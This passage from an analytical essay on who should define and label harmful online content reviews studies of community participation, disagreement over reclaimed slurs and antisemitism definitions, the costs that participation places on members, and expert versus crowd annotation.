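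### When members write the definition

Members who only label posts must work with a definition that somebody else wrote. If it covers only slurs and threats, they cannot record that a picture makes adults like them look like children. Participatory design would let them help write the definition. The approach began in Scandinavia in the 1970s, when researchers and trade unions sought ways for workers to help shape the computer systems their employers were introducing. *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* cites a stricter view from Gillian Diebold and Guoxiong Tan, under which rating images along several dimensions is not participatory if researchers chose the dimensions.

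Writing the definition also gives community members more power than labelling posts does, because a definition affects every post, while a label directly affects only one. Fortuna and colleagues call defining hate speech a political task, since whoever does it determines which groups get protection and which speech a platform may punish.

In *STELA*, Bergman, Marchal and colleagues (2024) tried a version of this at Google DeepMind, with rules for chatbots instead of social media posts. They held eight focus groups with 44 people from four communities in the United States: women, Latinos, African Americans and Southeast Asians. Each community met separately. Participants read conversations in which a chatbot had given a questionable answer, rated how appropriate the answer was, and discussed their reasons in a 90-minute session. Two of the researchers then turned the comments into 38 rules.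 For instance, when a participant said an answer "came off as judgmental and mean", they wrote a rule against being rude or judgemental towards users. Outside experts checked that the rules matched what people had said.

Some of the comments support the argument from knowledge. One chatbot answer attributed the shortage of African Americans in technology to unequal access to computers and the internet. A participant called this "partly correct" but objected that it left out how state administrations "don't provide the same services to black schools". An outsider could easily have judged the answer neutral. Latino participants wanted chatbots to avoid the term "illegal aliens" for undocumented immigrants, and African American participants did not want them to infer race from skin colour.

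Bergman and colleagues compared the communities' 38 rules with three lists written by AI developers. Rules against harmful content made up 11% of the communities' list and between 31% and 73% of the developers' lists. Rules about impartiality made up 21% of the communities' list and at most 4% of the others. The difference on harm may be partly because the researchers left out the most toxic conversations to spare the participants, who therefore had less open abuse to object to. No group of other Americans discussed the same conversations, so the study cannot show whether participants wanted impartiality as members of marginalised communities or as people who use chatbots.

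Bergman and colleagues acknowledge that their process was not fully participatory, because participants did not propose the rules or control the study's materials. They also warn that a community's rules can conflict with human rights or the law. Their consultations with experts revealed some tensions of this kind, and in those cases they think deferring to the experts may be necessary.

### The Microsoft disability study

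*Harm is not Universal* (Xu, Thieme and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study, tested whether software can apply a definition of harm made for one community. It concerns AI-generated images of people who are blind or have low vision and of people with dwarfism. The guideline for each group lists six harms.

For blind and low-vision people, the harms are deformed bodies, unrealistic or mechanical eyes, out-of-place eye coverings such as blindfolds, the wrong kind of walking stick, a guide cane in an unnatural position, and braille devices that could not work. For people with dwarfism, they are images with no people or with no one who has dwarfism, adults who look like children, fantasy characters, entertainers in costume, and women or children with beards.

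Members of each community wrote 400 descriptions of everyday scenes that reflected how they wished to appear. The researchers gave each description to three image generators, which produced 1,200 images per community. At least one of the harms appeared in 32.2% of the images for blind and low-vision people and 37.5% of those for people with dwarfism, although counts elsewhere in the paper imply 38.3% for the second group. Two existing detectors, LlavaGuard and ShieldGemma 2, classified all 2,400 images as safe.

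The detectors missed the image because their developers built them to find things like violence, hate and sexual content, and an image of a blind man wearing a blindfold at breakfast shows none of these. More careful labelling under the old definition would not have caught it. This is good evidence that somebody who knows the community should help write the definition.

The communities had a limited part in writing these guidelines. Expert researchers with long-standing ties to the two communities drafted the list of harms, and two disability advocacy organisations then checked and refined the guidelines. Five experts labelled the images, because Xu and colleagues did not want to expose community members to large numbers of demeaning pictures of people like themselves. That is a serious reason, but without members' labels the study cannot test whether they would have labelled the images better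 than outsiders. Xu and colleagues leave open who should have the authority to add to or change the guidelines.

Before dividing up the work, three experts labelled the same 100 images for each community. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (corrected for chance, like Krippendorff's alpha), was 0.65 for blindness and low vision and 0.97 for dwarfism. The dwarfism figure mostly reflects the easy question of whether an image showed anyone with dwarfism at all. Kappa was only 0.22 on whether an image made adults look like children. That figure is unreliable because few images in the sample raised the problem, but community members might have the most to add on judgements like this.

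Xu and colleagues then gave the guidelines to 15 models and scored each model by F1, which combines the share of flagged images that are harmful with the share of harmful images that the model flags. A perfect score is 1. Most models scored close to zero because they flagged almost none of the harmful images. Several improved once the researchers added a few labelled examples, turned the guidelines into yes-or-no questions, or gave small models extra training.

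| Method | Blind and low vision | Dwarfism |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| Flagging every image | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| Copying the label of the most similar training image | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| Best model with the guideline alone | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| Best model with examples or questions | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| Best small model with extra training | 0.48 | 0.59 |

The best model's score of 0.50 for blind and low-vision people looks poor because it is barely higher than the score for flagging every image, which follows from the share of harmful images. For dwarfism, 0.78 is a real improvement over flagging everything, though still below the roughly 0.9 that Xu and colleagues cite for general toxicity. Training on 600 examples raised the dwarfism score above 0.8 but hardly helped with blindness and low vision. The newest model tested was GPT-5, from August 2025, so current models may do better.

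A community that controls its definition of harm must also be able to amend it. When the researchers deleted one harm from the guideline after training, the small models' scores on the other harms changed by 16% to 23% on average, although their wording stayed the same. Adding a harm changed the scores by 18% to 29%. With yes-or-no questions, developers can amend the list without retraining the model.

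*Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers*, a later study involving some of the same researchers, gave communities more control. Three organisations, representing blind and low-vision people in Kenya, people of short stature in Kenya and little people in the United States, each collected 400 photographs showing how members wanted to appear. One lead from each community then rated AI-generated images from 1 to 5, and the researchers trained a model on the ratings. The ratings measure good representation, not harm, and the researchers had removed the most offensive images before the leads saw them.

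When used to filter new images, the trained models let through 20% to 50% of those the leads had rated poor, while the same model without the training let through 95% to 100%. The trained models kept 69% to 90% of the good images. A few hundred ratings were therefore enough to teach a model something of one person's standard, though that standard was not entirely consistent. When the lead for blind and low-vision Kenyans rated images a second time, agreement with the first ratings was 0.54 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Other members of the community might have rated the images differently.

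## Who speaks for a community whose members disagree?

Members of a targeted community often disagree about a post, and they may not even agree about who belongs to the community. This complicates the case for giving the community a say. A platform that wants to follow the community's judgement has to choose which members to ask, and that choice can decide the post's label before anyone has read it.

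### Reclaimed slurs

If people understand their own group's speech better than outsiders do, they should be good at judging reclaimed slurs. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, asked members of three communities about slurs aimed at them: Black raters about the n-word, LGBTQIA+ raters about the f-word, and women about the b-word. The researchers chose 100 texts for each slur, mostly from Twitter. Raters said whether the slur was derogatory, whom it was directed at and whether it could be a reclaimed use. They also said whether they would want a moderation system to report the text as hate speech, first if its author belonged to the group and then if the author did not.

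The researchers received 21 completed tasks, so only six to nine people rated each slur. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.15 for the f-word, 0.06 for the n-word and 0.21 for the b-word, where 0.80 counts as high. These figures match the averages of seven questions, one of which was optional and had almost no agreement. The question closest to a real moderation decision was whether to report a text by a fellow member. Its alpha was between 0.17 and 0.20 for all three slurs, which is a little higher than the overall figure for the n-word but still very low.

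But a low alpha doesn't always mean that people disagree much. If each rater independently says "report" to 95% of texts, any two raters will agree about 90% of the time, yet alpha will be about 0 because chance would produce just as much agreement. Something like this may explain the lowest alpha for reporting, −0.06, which came from asking about the n-word when the author was not Black. Both people interviewed about the word thought that only Black people should use it, so the raters may have largely agreed on that question.

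In interviews, seven raters linked their judgements to where and when they had come across the words. Both people who discussed the b-word had first known it as a misogynist insult and met reclaimed uses later, through college, social media and other communities. One said people in some other countries use it more openly to attack women than people in the United States do. Others mentioned differences between generations, and between the two common spellings of the n-word. One trans interviewee did not reclaim the f-word, which they saw as a word cisgender gay men had reclaimed. By that account, some raters the study counted as ingroup did not belong to the ingroup for the slur they were labelling.

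Some posts were also too short to interpret. One said that certain women "want a lemonade moment so bad". One rater took this as a reference to the singer Beyoncé, who released an album called *Lemonade*, while another thought it was nonsense.

Chance and colleagues conclude that disagreement is a meaningful part of how communities understand these words, not rater error. The interviews support that, but the labels probably contain error too. The raters received no training, some spoke English as a second language, and some texts used the b-word for a dog or the f-word for cigarettes. Asking the same people to label the same texts again a month later would show how much of the disagreement reflects settled opinion. The study also had no raters from outside these communities, so it can't show whether members disagree more than other people would.

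The researchers recruited through Black in AI, Queer in AI and Women in ML, which are networks for people who work on AI. They wanted raters with similar education and some knowledge of content moderation, and they do not claim that the results generalise. The sample is enough to show that people who share an identity can label the same content differently, but it is too small and unusual to estimate how divided Black people or women are in general.

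The raters disagreed with one another, and Perspective API's scores matched their views poorly. For the n-word, the tool's score differed from the share of raters who wanted a text reported by 0.42 on average when they imagined a Black author, but by only 0.14 when they imagined an author who was not Black. In effect, the tool scored every text as if its author were not Black. Adding information about the author's identity might reduce these errors, but Chance and colleagues oppose software that guesses people's identities because it would support surveillance.

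### Experience that raters bring to mind

Even if a platform finds raters with relevant experience, they may not draw on it while working through a list of posts. In *Activating the Annotator*, Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed (2026) tested whether prompting raters to do so changes their labels. They had 104 people in the United States and Canada each rate ten of 30 artificial posts from 1 (not harmful) to 5 (clearly harmful). The posts concerned immigration, religion, or gender and sexuality, and were deliberately ambiguous. They contained no slurs or threats, but someone from the group in question might plausibly read them differently from an outsider.

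Half of the raters had experience related to their topic, such as migrants who rated posts on immigration and members of religious minorities who rated posts on religion. These raters found the posts more relevant to their own lives, but their harm ratings did not differ significantly from the other raters' (p = .61). If experience had no effect, about 61% of such experiments would still show a gap at least this large.

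Before rating, sixty of the raters, some with relevant experience and some without, read a short story about a public dispute, such as a town hall meeting on housing for migrants, and discussed it with a chatbot that asked about their own lives. A language model turned their answers into a first-person account, which they could reread while rating. Their average harm rating was 3.12, compared with 2.78 for raters who did not do the exercise. They also agreed less with each other (alpha of 0.066 versus 0.111).

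Munir and colleagues offer two explanations for the higher ratings. The exercise may have helped people notice harm they would have missed. Or it may have led them to think the researchers wanted them to find harm, which psychologists call a demand characteristic. The researchers favour the first explanation because agreement fell, whereas that belief should have pushed everyone towards the same answer.

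That argument is weaker than it looks, because the ratings would also have moved apart if some raters followed the hint and others ignored it. The posts about gender are better evidence. Their ratings spread out more than those on any other topic, but the average fell only slightly, from 2.94 to 2.88, when a general hint to find harm should have raised it. This is only suggestive, because there were at most ten such posts.

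The null result for experience is also uncertain. The experiment only just detected a 0.34-point difference between raters who did the exercise and those who did not, so it could easily have missed a smaller effect of experience. Like many of the earlier studies that found little effect of demographics, it also used broad categories. For posts on religion, it counted a Buddhist as having relevant experience whichever faith the post was about.

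The exercise had a larger effect on raters without the relevant experience. In a sample of their written explanations, the share that mentioned their own background rose from 10% to 48%. On questions of gender and sexuality, they sometimes drew on their social class or the region where they grew up. That may make them more thoughtful raters, but growing up poor doesn't qualify a straight man to speak for gay people.

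### When members should represent members

Political theorists have faced a similar problem with legislatures. In *Should Blacks Represent Blacks and Women Represent Women?* (1999), the political scientist Jane Mansbridge answers her title question with a "contingent yes". She argues that disadvantaged groups benefit from "descriptive" representatives, who share their experiences or visible characteristics, in at least four situations: when members distrust outsiders, when they have not yet worked out what their interests are, when others have long doubted their ability to govern, and when they see the government as having little legitimacy.

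Distrust and unformed interests are the most relevant to harm labels. One person whom Chance and colleagues interviewed distrusted automated moderation partly because they had lost a Facebook Marketplace account for having the word "trans" in their profile. People with such experiences may speak more freely to someone who has had them too. When a harm is new, members may have no settled position for an outsider to look up. Before the Microsoft disability study, for instance, probably few people outside the communities concerned had thought about how image generators draw people with dwarfism.

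Mansbridge distinguishes between deliberation, in which representatives try to understand an issue, and aggregation, in which they count votes to settle a conflict. Shared experience matters most for deliberation, because nobody can predict which details will be relevant. For a simple vote, an outsider can represent a group well enough if the outsider would lose the next election by ignoring its interests. Users don't elect a platform's policy team or raters, so a community can't vote out an outsider who represents it badly.

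In principle, one person could bring a group's perspective to a discussion, but Mansbridge gives several reasons for including more. Members develop ideas together, they may hesitate to voice an unpopular view alone, and one person can't sit on every committee. Most importantly, one person can't represent the disagreements within a group. Mansbridge's example is two Black members of the US Congress in the 1980s. William Gray, who chaired the House Budget Committee, did not support the Congressional Black Caucus's alternative budget. George Crockett condemned the State Department for refusing a visa to the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat. In Mansbridge's view, Congress represented African Americans better with both men than it would have with only one of them.

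A platform that consults a community should choose members who are likely to disagree. A panel on the f-slur might include older gay men who remember it as a threat, younger ones who use it among friends, and trans people who don't regard it as theirs. If the platform then keeps only the majority label, it loses much of the benefit of inviting them all.

Descriptive representation also has drawbacks. The greatest, according to Mansbridge, is essentialism, the assumption that all members of a group share some essential nature. Another is weaker accountability, because people may trust a representative who resembles them without checking what that person does. This problem is probably worse in labelling than in politics, because members of a community rarely know who labelled posts in their name, while voters can look up how a legislator voted.

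Mansbridge suggests three questions for deciding which groups should get special representation. Does the group have fewer representatives than chance would explain? Do its members consider themselves able to represent themselves? Have dominant groups ever deliberately made it difficult for them to do so? Supporters of a football club may receive a lot of abuse online, but they would fail the third test. A group that passes it has a claim based on its history, which doesn't depend on its members thinking alike.

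Two decades later, in *"A Contingent 'Yes'" Revisited* (2023), Mansbridge still found the four situations usually relevant, but accepted that the original article had paid too little attention to cases where only power can counteract power. Having its own members in a legislature may not be enough for a group if others intend to exclude them. By the same reasoning, a well-chosen panel will achieve little if the platform has already decided to ignore it.

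### Whoever is already in the room

The philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò is concerned with how members get onto the panel. In his 2020 essay *Being-in-the-Room Privilege*, he describes a call with Helen, a freelance journalist who offered him a story because she had "no idea what it's like to be Black". Táíwò is Black, but he is also a professor whose parents entered the United States as skilled workers. He writes that if he had grown up in the kind of poor, segregated neighbourhood Helen had in mind, they probably would not have been on the phone together.

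Táíwò accepts the basic claims of standpoint theory but objects to the habit of deferring to whichever member of a group happens to be present. Education, immigration law and money all affect who takes part in influential discussions, so the members who do tend to differ from those who don't, often in ways that matter to the discussion. Deferring to them leads to what he calls elite capture, in which a group's most advantaged people control its agenda and resources.

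Community members who join consultations run by platforms or researchers usually have internet access, free time, fluent English and a connection to an organisation that the platform or researchers know. Chance and colleagues recruited their raters from professional AI networks, and a Black AI researcher may have little in common with a Black teenager whose posts a filter keeps removing. The researchers acknowledge this limitation, but a company that publishes only the words "labelled by members of the community" leaves it out.

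Táíwò concedes that deference is often an improvement on what came before, and that the person deferred to may well know more than anyone else in the room. But he thinks it also lets the people who defer avoid responsibility, and he would rather build new institutions. His example is Flint, Michigan, where officials insisted that contaminated water was safe to drink. Residents collected samples from their neighbours, worked with scientists who had laboratories and proved the official report wrong, rather than asking anyone to defer to their experience of being poisoned. He notes that the emergency manager who oversaw the switch to the contaminated supply was African American, like many residents.

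Pearlman and Williams give the best reply in *Why You Ought to Defer*. They imagine a non-binary customer who tells a restaurant owner that a mermaid on the sign for an all-gender bathroom is harmful. They argue that the owner has a duty to defer, because the customer knows more about such harms and deserves respect when describing them. Stronger considerations can override this duty. It applies separately to belief and action, since the owner could take the sign down without believing it does harm.

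They reply to Táíwò that people should listen to whoever is in the room without treating that person as representative. A well-off Black colleague who describes discrimination in powerful institutions is a good witness to that discrimination, but not to the lives of all Black people. Listeners also have a duty to seek out members in different positions. If members broadly agree and one person dissents, listeners should at least suspend belief in what the dissenter says. If equally credible members conflict, listeners have no duty to defer to any one of them and must do more research or use their own judgement.

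This is a good answer to Táíwò's complaint about individuals, but it does not give a platform a way to label disputed posts. A philosopher can suspend belief, but a moderator still has to leave the post up or take it down, and either choice sides with some members against others. The bathroom sign is also an unusually easy case for acting without conviction, because removing it barely affects the owner, whereas removing a reclaimed slur silences the member who wrote it.

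Tilton and Toole, in *Standpoint Epistemology and the Epistemology of Deference*, side with Táíwò. They would give special weight to what marginalised people say about their own oppression, but they object that people who merely defer stop asking why, and so cannot recognise the same wrong elsewhere. The owner who removes the mermaid without understanding the complaint may replace it with an alien and so repeat the wrong. In the same way, a moderation team that records members' verdicts without their reasons will struggle to judge the next post. This supports asking members for explanations as well as labels, and keeping the explanations that conflict.

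### Two definitions of antisemitism

Organised parts of a community can support different rules, as they have in the dispute over how to define antisemitism. In 2016 the International Holocaust Remembrance Alliance (IHRA), an intergovernmental body, adopted a working definition that describes antisemitism as "a certain perception of Jews, which may be expressed as hatred toward Jews". It comes with eleven examples, most of which mention Israel. In 2021 about 200 scholars, many of them Jewish, published the Jerusalem Declaration on Antisemitism as an alternative. It defines antisemitism as "discrimination, prejudice, hostility or violence against Jews as Jews" and adds fifteen guidelines.

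The two texts agree on a good deal. Both treat holding Jews collectively responsible for Israel's conduct as antisemitic, so raters could apply either definition to a post saying that Jews in Paris should answer for what Israel does and reach the same label.

Suppose someone writes, "Israel is a racist project and should become one state with equal rights for everyone." The IHRA definition lists the claim that the existence of a State of Israel is a racist endeavour among its examples of antisemitism, so the post could be labelled antisemitic. However, the definition also calls for considering the overall context and excludes criticism like that levelled at other countries. Under the Jerusalem Declaration, opposing Zionism or supporting a single state with full equality is not antisemitic in itself, but denying the right of Jews in Israel to live and flourish there as Jews is. A rater using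 the declaration would probably not label the post antisemitic unless something else in it showed hostility to Jews.

Supporters of the IHRA definition argue that people often disguise attacks on Jews as attacks on Israel, and that many Jews experience a denial of Israel's right to exist as an attack on them. They say a definition that ignored this would miss harm that members of the community recognise. Supporters of the Jerusalem Declaration reply that the IHRA's examples are vague enough for authorities to punish ordinary political speech, including speech by Jews. Kenneth Stern, who led the drafting of the text the IHRA definition is based on, has opposed using it to police speech at universities.

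Governments have continued to adopt the IHRA definition in 2026. Italy's lower house passed a law containing it in November by 147 votes to 93 (The Jerusalem Post, *Italy adopts IHRA definition of antisemitism in new law*). Peru adopted it in October (The Jewish Press, *Peru adopts IHRA definition of antisemitism*, 2026). In August the Dominican Republic announced that it would become the seventh Latin American state to adopt it (Wagenheim, *Dominican Republic to adopt IHRA definition of antisemitism*, 2026).

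Jewish organisations disagree about the IHRA definition of antisemitism. Italian Jewish groups welcomed the new law adopting it in Italy and rejected the claim that the law could stifle criticism of Israel (Cregor, *Italy formally adopts IHRA definition of antisemitism*, 2026). Amnesty International warned that the law might restrict free expression (Tachles, *IHRA-Antisemitismusdefinition wird Gesetz*, 2026). In Australia, the government's antisemitism envoy wants to embed the definition in government, schools and universities. The Jewish Council of Australia called the envoy's report "Orwellian" (National Secular Lobby, *What is the IHRA antisemitism definition, and why is it contested?*, 2026). The British government faces a lawsuit over schools adopting the definition (The Jerusalem Post, *British gov't faces lawsuit over schools adopting IHRA antisemitism definition*).

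A definition can be hard to separate from the protection it is meant to give. In November the European Union of Jewish Students asked the European Youth Forum to call for tougher action on antisemitism. When delegates tried to vote separately on adopting the IHRA definition of antisemitism, the students withdrew the whole motion, according to Cregor (2026), in *European Youth Forum rejects call for tougher action on antisemitism*. The delegates may have thought they were offering the students most of what they wanted, but the students, the members of the targeted community in this case, evidently did not think action was worth having without the definition.

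Social media companies are freer than legislatures to borrow parts of a definition. In 2020 more than 120 organisations urged Facebook to adopt the IHRA definition of antisemitism in full. Facebook kept its own rules, which it said drew on the definition. In July 2024 its parent company, Meta, said it would remove more posts attacking "Zionists" where the word stood for Jews or Israelis, while still allowing criticism of Zionism as a political movement. Meta had heard from groups that disagreed, and it then had to judge what the word meant in each post.

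A survey of Jews would be a better way to find out which definition has more support than counting press releases. But someone would still have to decide whether to survey Jews worldwide or only those in the country concerned, and how much protection to give the minority. Palestinians also have a stake, because the definition affects how they may describe their own history. In 2020 more than 120 Palestinian and Arab academics, journalists and intellectuals published a letter objecting to the IHRA definition on such grounds. So even a known majority view among Jews could not settle which definition to use.

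A platform can reasonably rely on Jewish organisations' judgement where the two definitions agree. Where they differ, a platform that chooses which organisation to follow is also choosing the rule, and it hides that decision if it says it is "listening to the community". The platform would be more honest if it published the disputed cases, said which rule it applies to them and explained why.

### What taking part costs members

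Asking more members, and asking them more carefully, increases the burden on the people moderation is supposed to protect. Suppose a platform wants 20 raters from a small community to judge each of 10,000 posts, and 200 members agree to help. Each of them will have to read 1,000 posts, many of them insults to people like themselves.

Reading abuse is itself a burden, and the Microsoft disability study used experts partly to spare community members from it. Participants in Munir and colleagues' exercise had to do more than read, and several described discrimination, religious hostility or insecure immigration status to the chatbot. The researchers limited the length of the conversation and did not press people who gave short answers on sensitive subjects. They argue that anyone using the method on a large scale should count emotional labour as a burden on workers.

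These burdens can also distort the labels. Chance and colleagues rightly screened out people who were uncomfortable with the task, and 61% of those who completed the first survey never finished the labelling. If the people a slur hurts most are the most likely to drop out, the remaining raters will rate it as less harmful than the whole community would. Higher pay might persuade some people to stay. The raters received a $45 gift card for labelling 100 texts, or 45 cents per text, with six or seven questions about each.

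Much of the work is unpaid. One person interviewed by Chance and colleagues described organising local networks to report abusive accounts together, so that the platform would enforce its own rules. Members also spend time explaining to outsiders why something is offensive. Pearlman and Williams think that people who ask for such explanations should be prepared to hear "no". Tilton and Toole see the burden as a further reason against habitual deference, because such deference leaves marginalised people with all the work of getting things right.

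In *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020), Sloane, Moss and colleagues distinguish between participation as work, as consultation and as justice. People who label data or solve image puzzles on websites take part as workers, often without being paid or knowing it. Consultation brings people in briefly to comment on a project that others control. Participation as justice requires a lasting relationship in which the people affected share power over what developers build. Sloane and colleagues use the term "participation-washing" for presenting work or consultation as justice.

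Consultation that changes nothing may be worse than none, because members give their time and effort while the company gains a reputation for listening. Outsiders cannot always tell when this has happened, because a platform that listened may still have good reasons to reject a proposal, particularly when other members oppose it. A platform could show whether it listened by promising in advance which decisions are open, then publishing what members recommended, what it changed and why it refused the rest. Members could then decide whether to take part again.

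## What can trained experts settle?

When members of a community disagree about a post, a platform may ask a trained expert to decide. Domain experts have different kinds of knowledge. Scholars of hate speech know where a stereotype comes from and how people have disguised it. Lawyers know what a statute requires. Activists have often read thousands of abusive posts while trying to get platforms to remove them. Other people are experts from lived experience and may have no qualifications.

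Someone with this last kind of expertise may also belong to a targeted community, but researchers choose experts for what they know about the content. A man who has left a gang can explain a threat one gang makes against another, even if it doesn't target any group he identifies with.

### Experience as expertise

The SAFElab, a research group at Columbia University's School of Social Work, wanted software to find signs of coming violence in tweets by young people connected with Chicago gangs, so that social workers could step in. Frey, Patton and colleagues (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence and Inclusion*, report that the lab hired two young men, one Black and one Latino, who had left gangs and completed a violence prevention programme. The two men wrote explanations of 185 tweets.

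One tweet seemed to deny involvement in a killing, but the experts recognised it as a line from a song by the Chicago rapper Lil Durk. They also explained that a clapping-hands emoji could mean shooting someone, and that some gang members called marijuana by the name of a rival they claimed to have killed. An outsider could easily think the lyric referred to a real death, or miss that a remark about marijuana was also a boast about a killing.

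At first the two young men left out much of what the lab needed because they assumed everybody knew it. The lab had them go through tweets with people who knew nothing about gangs until the men could see what needed explaining. Social work students then learned from their explanations and labelled a larger collection of tweets for aggression and loss. When two students disagreed, one of the young men or a specialist from the lab chose between their interpretations.

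Frey and colleagues did not measure how often the young men were right, and the two sometimes interpreted the same tweet differently. But anyone can check some of their explanations by looking up the song.

A second SAFElab study, *Annotating Twitter Data from Vulnerable Populations* (Patton, Blandfort and colleagues, 2019), compared how two experts and two trained social work students labelled 1,851 tweets with images. The experts were Black Chicagoans, a community member and an outreach worker for a violence prevention organisation. They marked 13.4% and 20.3% of the tweets as aggressive, while the students marked 2.9% and 4.8%. In about 95% of the groups' disagreements about aggression, the experts saw it and the students did not.

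Many of these disagreements involved hand gestures. The groups disagreed about aggression on 19% of all tweets, but on about 42% of those with a hand gesture in the picture. The experts could tell "throwing up" a gang's sign, which shows support, from "throwing it down", which shows contempt. Patton and colleagues point out that hiring more students would probably not have revealed what the gestures meant, because neither student treated them as evidence of aggression.

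Local knowledge made less difference to the other labels. The experts' and students' labels for whether a tweet expressed loss had a correlation of 0.84, where 1 is perfect. The experts still noticed clues the students could not, such as a handmade card of a kind that people send from prison, but these were too rare to change the overall figure much.

Differences in knowledge may not fully explain the gap on aggression. The lab trained the students to look for alternative meanings but deliberately gave the experts no definition of aggression. Patton and colleagues also suggest that the experts may have flagged more tweets to keep their community safe. Someone an expert knows could die if the expert misses a threat, whereas the same mistake would be a minor inconvenience to a student.

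Experts can identify what a gesture means, but how many false alarms to accept to catch one more threat depends on how much harm a false alarm does. The SAFElab shared its data and methods with community organisations and not with the police. If officers had used the system to choose whom to arrest, the same experts might reasonably have labelled fewer tweets aggressive, even with the same knowledge of gestures.

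### Experts and crowds

An early comparison found, by contrast, that crowd workers were more likely than experts to call a tweet hate speech. For *Are You a Racist or Am I Seeing Things?* (2016), Zeerak Talat, then publishing as Zeerak Waseem, compared how feminist and antiracist activists and amateurs hired online labeled tweets for racism and sexism. Classifiers trained on the activists' labels performed better, which could mean that the activists were right, or only that their labels were more consistent and so easier for a program to imitate.

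The Chicago experts flagged more than the students, but the activists flagged less than the amateurs, so a platform cannot assume that experts will make moderation stricter or more lenient. The students overlooked gestures that the Chicago experts could read. The amateurs may have reacted to rude words that the activists had learned to discount.

Three years later, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, tested whether expert labels led to fairer classifiers. They trained simple classifiers on five collections of labelled tweets, including Talat's. They then ran them on what they call Black-aligned and white-aligned tweets, written by people whose wording statistically resembled that of mostly Black or mostly white American neighbourhoods. The table gives the share of each group of tweets that the classifiers flagged.

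| Who labelled the training tweets | Category | Black-aligned | White-aligned | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activists (2016) | Sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% | 2.0 |
| Researchers (2016) | Sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% | 1.7 |
| Researchers (2017) | Harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% | 1.4 |
| Crowd workers (2017) | Hate speech | 4.9% | 1.9% | 2.6 |
| Crowd workers (2018) | Hate speech | 11.1% | 6.1% | 1.8 |

The program trained on the activists' labels flagged Black-aligned tweets as sexist at nearly twice the rate of white-aligned ones. Davidson and colleagues conclude that activists may be prone to biases similar to those of academics and crowd workers. The ratios in the table can't be used to rank the three kinds of rater, because the collections also differ in their tweets and categories.

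The result is also weaker evidence about the activists than about the program. The b-word appeared in 1.7% of Black-aligned tweets and 0.5% of white-aligned ones. Of the tweets containing it, the program flagged about 35% of the Black-aligned ones and 29% of the white-aligned ones as sexist. On those figures, tweets with this word account for roughly two-fifths of the gap. Even if the activists had judged every tweet correctly, a program that only counts words and short phrases could have learned to treat the word as sexist. Nobody checked how many of the tweets in each group really were sexist.

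Both studies are now mainly of historical interest, since developers no longer rely on such simple programs. More recent work compares the labels themselves. For *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues hired six crowd workers to label German TikTok comments for hostility to immigrants. One expert then labelled 120 of the comments without seeing the workers' labels.

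The expert agreed with the crowd's majority on 106 of the 120 comments (88.3%). Agreement was 96.3% (78 of 81) where the crowd was unanimous and 71.8% (28 of 39) where it was split. The expert also agreed more with individual crowd workers (average kappa 0.65) than those workers did with each other (0.47). Hakimi and colleagues take this as a reason to trust the majority vote. *Understanding and Analyzing Inappropriately Targeting Language in Online Discourse* (2025) reports a similar pattern and attributes it to the way a majority vote smooths out individual differences.

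On clear cases, then, a platform gains little by paying for an expert, because a few crowd workers will usually give the same answer. An expert could make more difference on contested comments, but the study can't show whether its one expert was right about the 11 comments on which the expert and the crowd disagreed, or whether a second expert would have agreed with the first.

Other evidence suggests experts disagree about hard cases too. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), subject-matter experts labelled ten texts on which language models largely agreed and ten on which the models were most divided. The experts agreed with each other 93% of the time on the first ten and substantially less on the others. Twenty texts is a small sample, but if the pattern holds for harmful content, experts agree less on the hard cases, where platforms most need their judgment.

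### Is there anything to be expert about?

Cercas Curry, Abercrombie and Talat (2024) argue in *Subjective Isms?* that defining hate speech as whatever a reader finds hateful confuses hate with offence. Under that definition, an expert would know more about the history of hate speech than other readers but would be no better at recognising it.

Cercas Curry and colleagues accept that offence is personal, and that only the reader knows how much a post has offended them. But racism, sexism and other "isms" depend on stereotypes, which a whole society shares. Researchers can catalogue a society's stereotypes about women, and people can recognise one without believing it. So whether a post uses such a stereotype is a question about the culture, and a rater can get it wrong. Cercas Curry and colleagues would ask raters whether a post refers to a stereotype about a group, and record separately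 how offensive they find it.

Suppose someone writes, "Women are too emotional to be judges." One reader is furious, another is bored and a third agrees. If the label records offence, a panel of people like the second and third readers will find the post harmless. But the post plainly ranks men above women by appealing to a familiar belief about women, whoever reads it. The argument seems right in this case, because the bored reader could recognise the stereotype and still be bored.

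But almost anyone who grew up with that stereotype can spot it, so the example doesn't show a need for experts. Experts are more useful with stereotypes that sound like compliments. Cercas Curry and colleagues give the example of the claim that women need to be protected, which some raters won't recognise as harmful. A feminist scholar could explain how people have used this idea to keep women out of jobs. Someone could accept all of that and still think "hate speech" is the wrong name for the claim, because whether it belongs under the same label as a death threat depends on how the label is defined.

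Hettiachchi, Holcombe-James and colleagues, in *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations* (2023), had 109 crowd workers label tweets sent to women in public life and compared their answers with expert labels. Workers' agreement with the experts depended significantly on their politics, personality and sexist attitudes. This seems to support the idea that some raters fail to see what is there. Cercas Curry and colleagues would expect something like this, since they think people avoid calling a statement sexist if they agree with it. But the result would look much the same if the experts had political views of their own, and Hettiachchi and colleagues say that the expert labels are not equivalent to ground truth.

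The tweet "Deport them all! #BuildThatWall" is harder to judge because it names no group and states no stereotype, though the hashtag makes it fairly clear whom "them" means. In *Hate Speech According to the Law*, Korre, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2024) asked three people with legal or criminological training whether each of 100 tweets, including this one, was prosecutable under the laws of Greece, Italy and the United Kingdom. Crowd workers had already labelled all 100 hateful. Two of the experts thought the call for deportation did not necessarily have a racial motive. The third took account of the political climate and the planned wall between the United States and Mexico, and judged the tweet prosecutable.

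Such disagreements were common. Average kappa was 0.42 for Italian law and 0.43 for UK law, but only 0.19 for Greek law. The raters split on 48 of the 100 tweets under Greek law and on 33 under each of the others. They were early in their careers (one was a doctoral candidate in criminal law and another a master's student in criminology), so experienced prosecutors might have agreed more. But they spent about three hours studying the laws and seven hours judging the tweets. They found it especially hard to tell whether a short tweet without context could incite violence.

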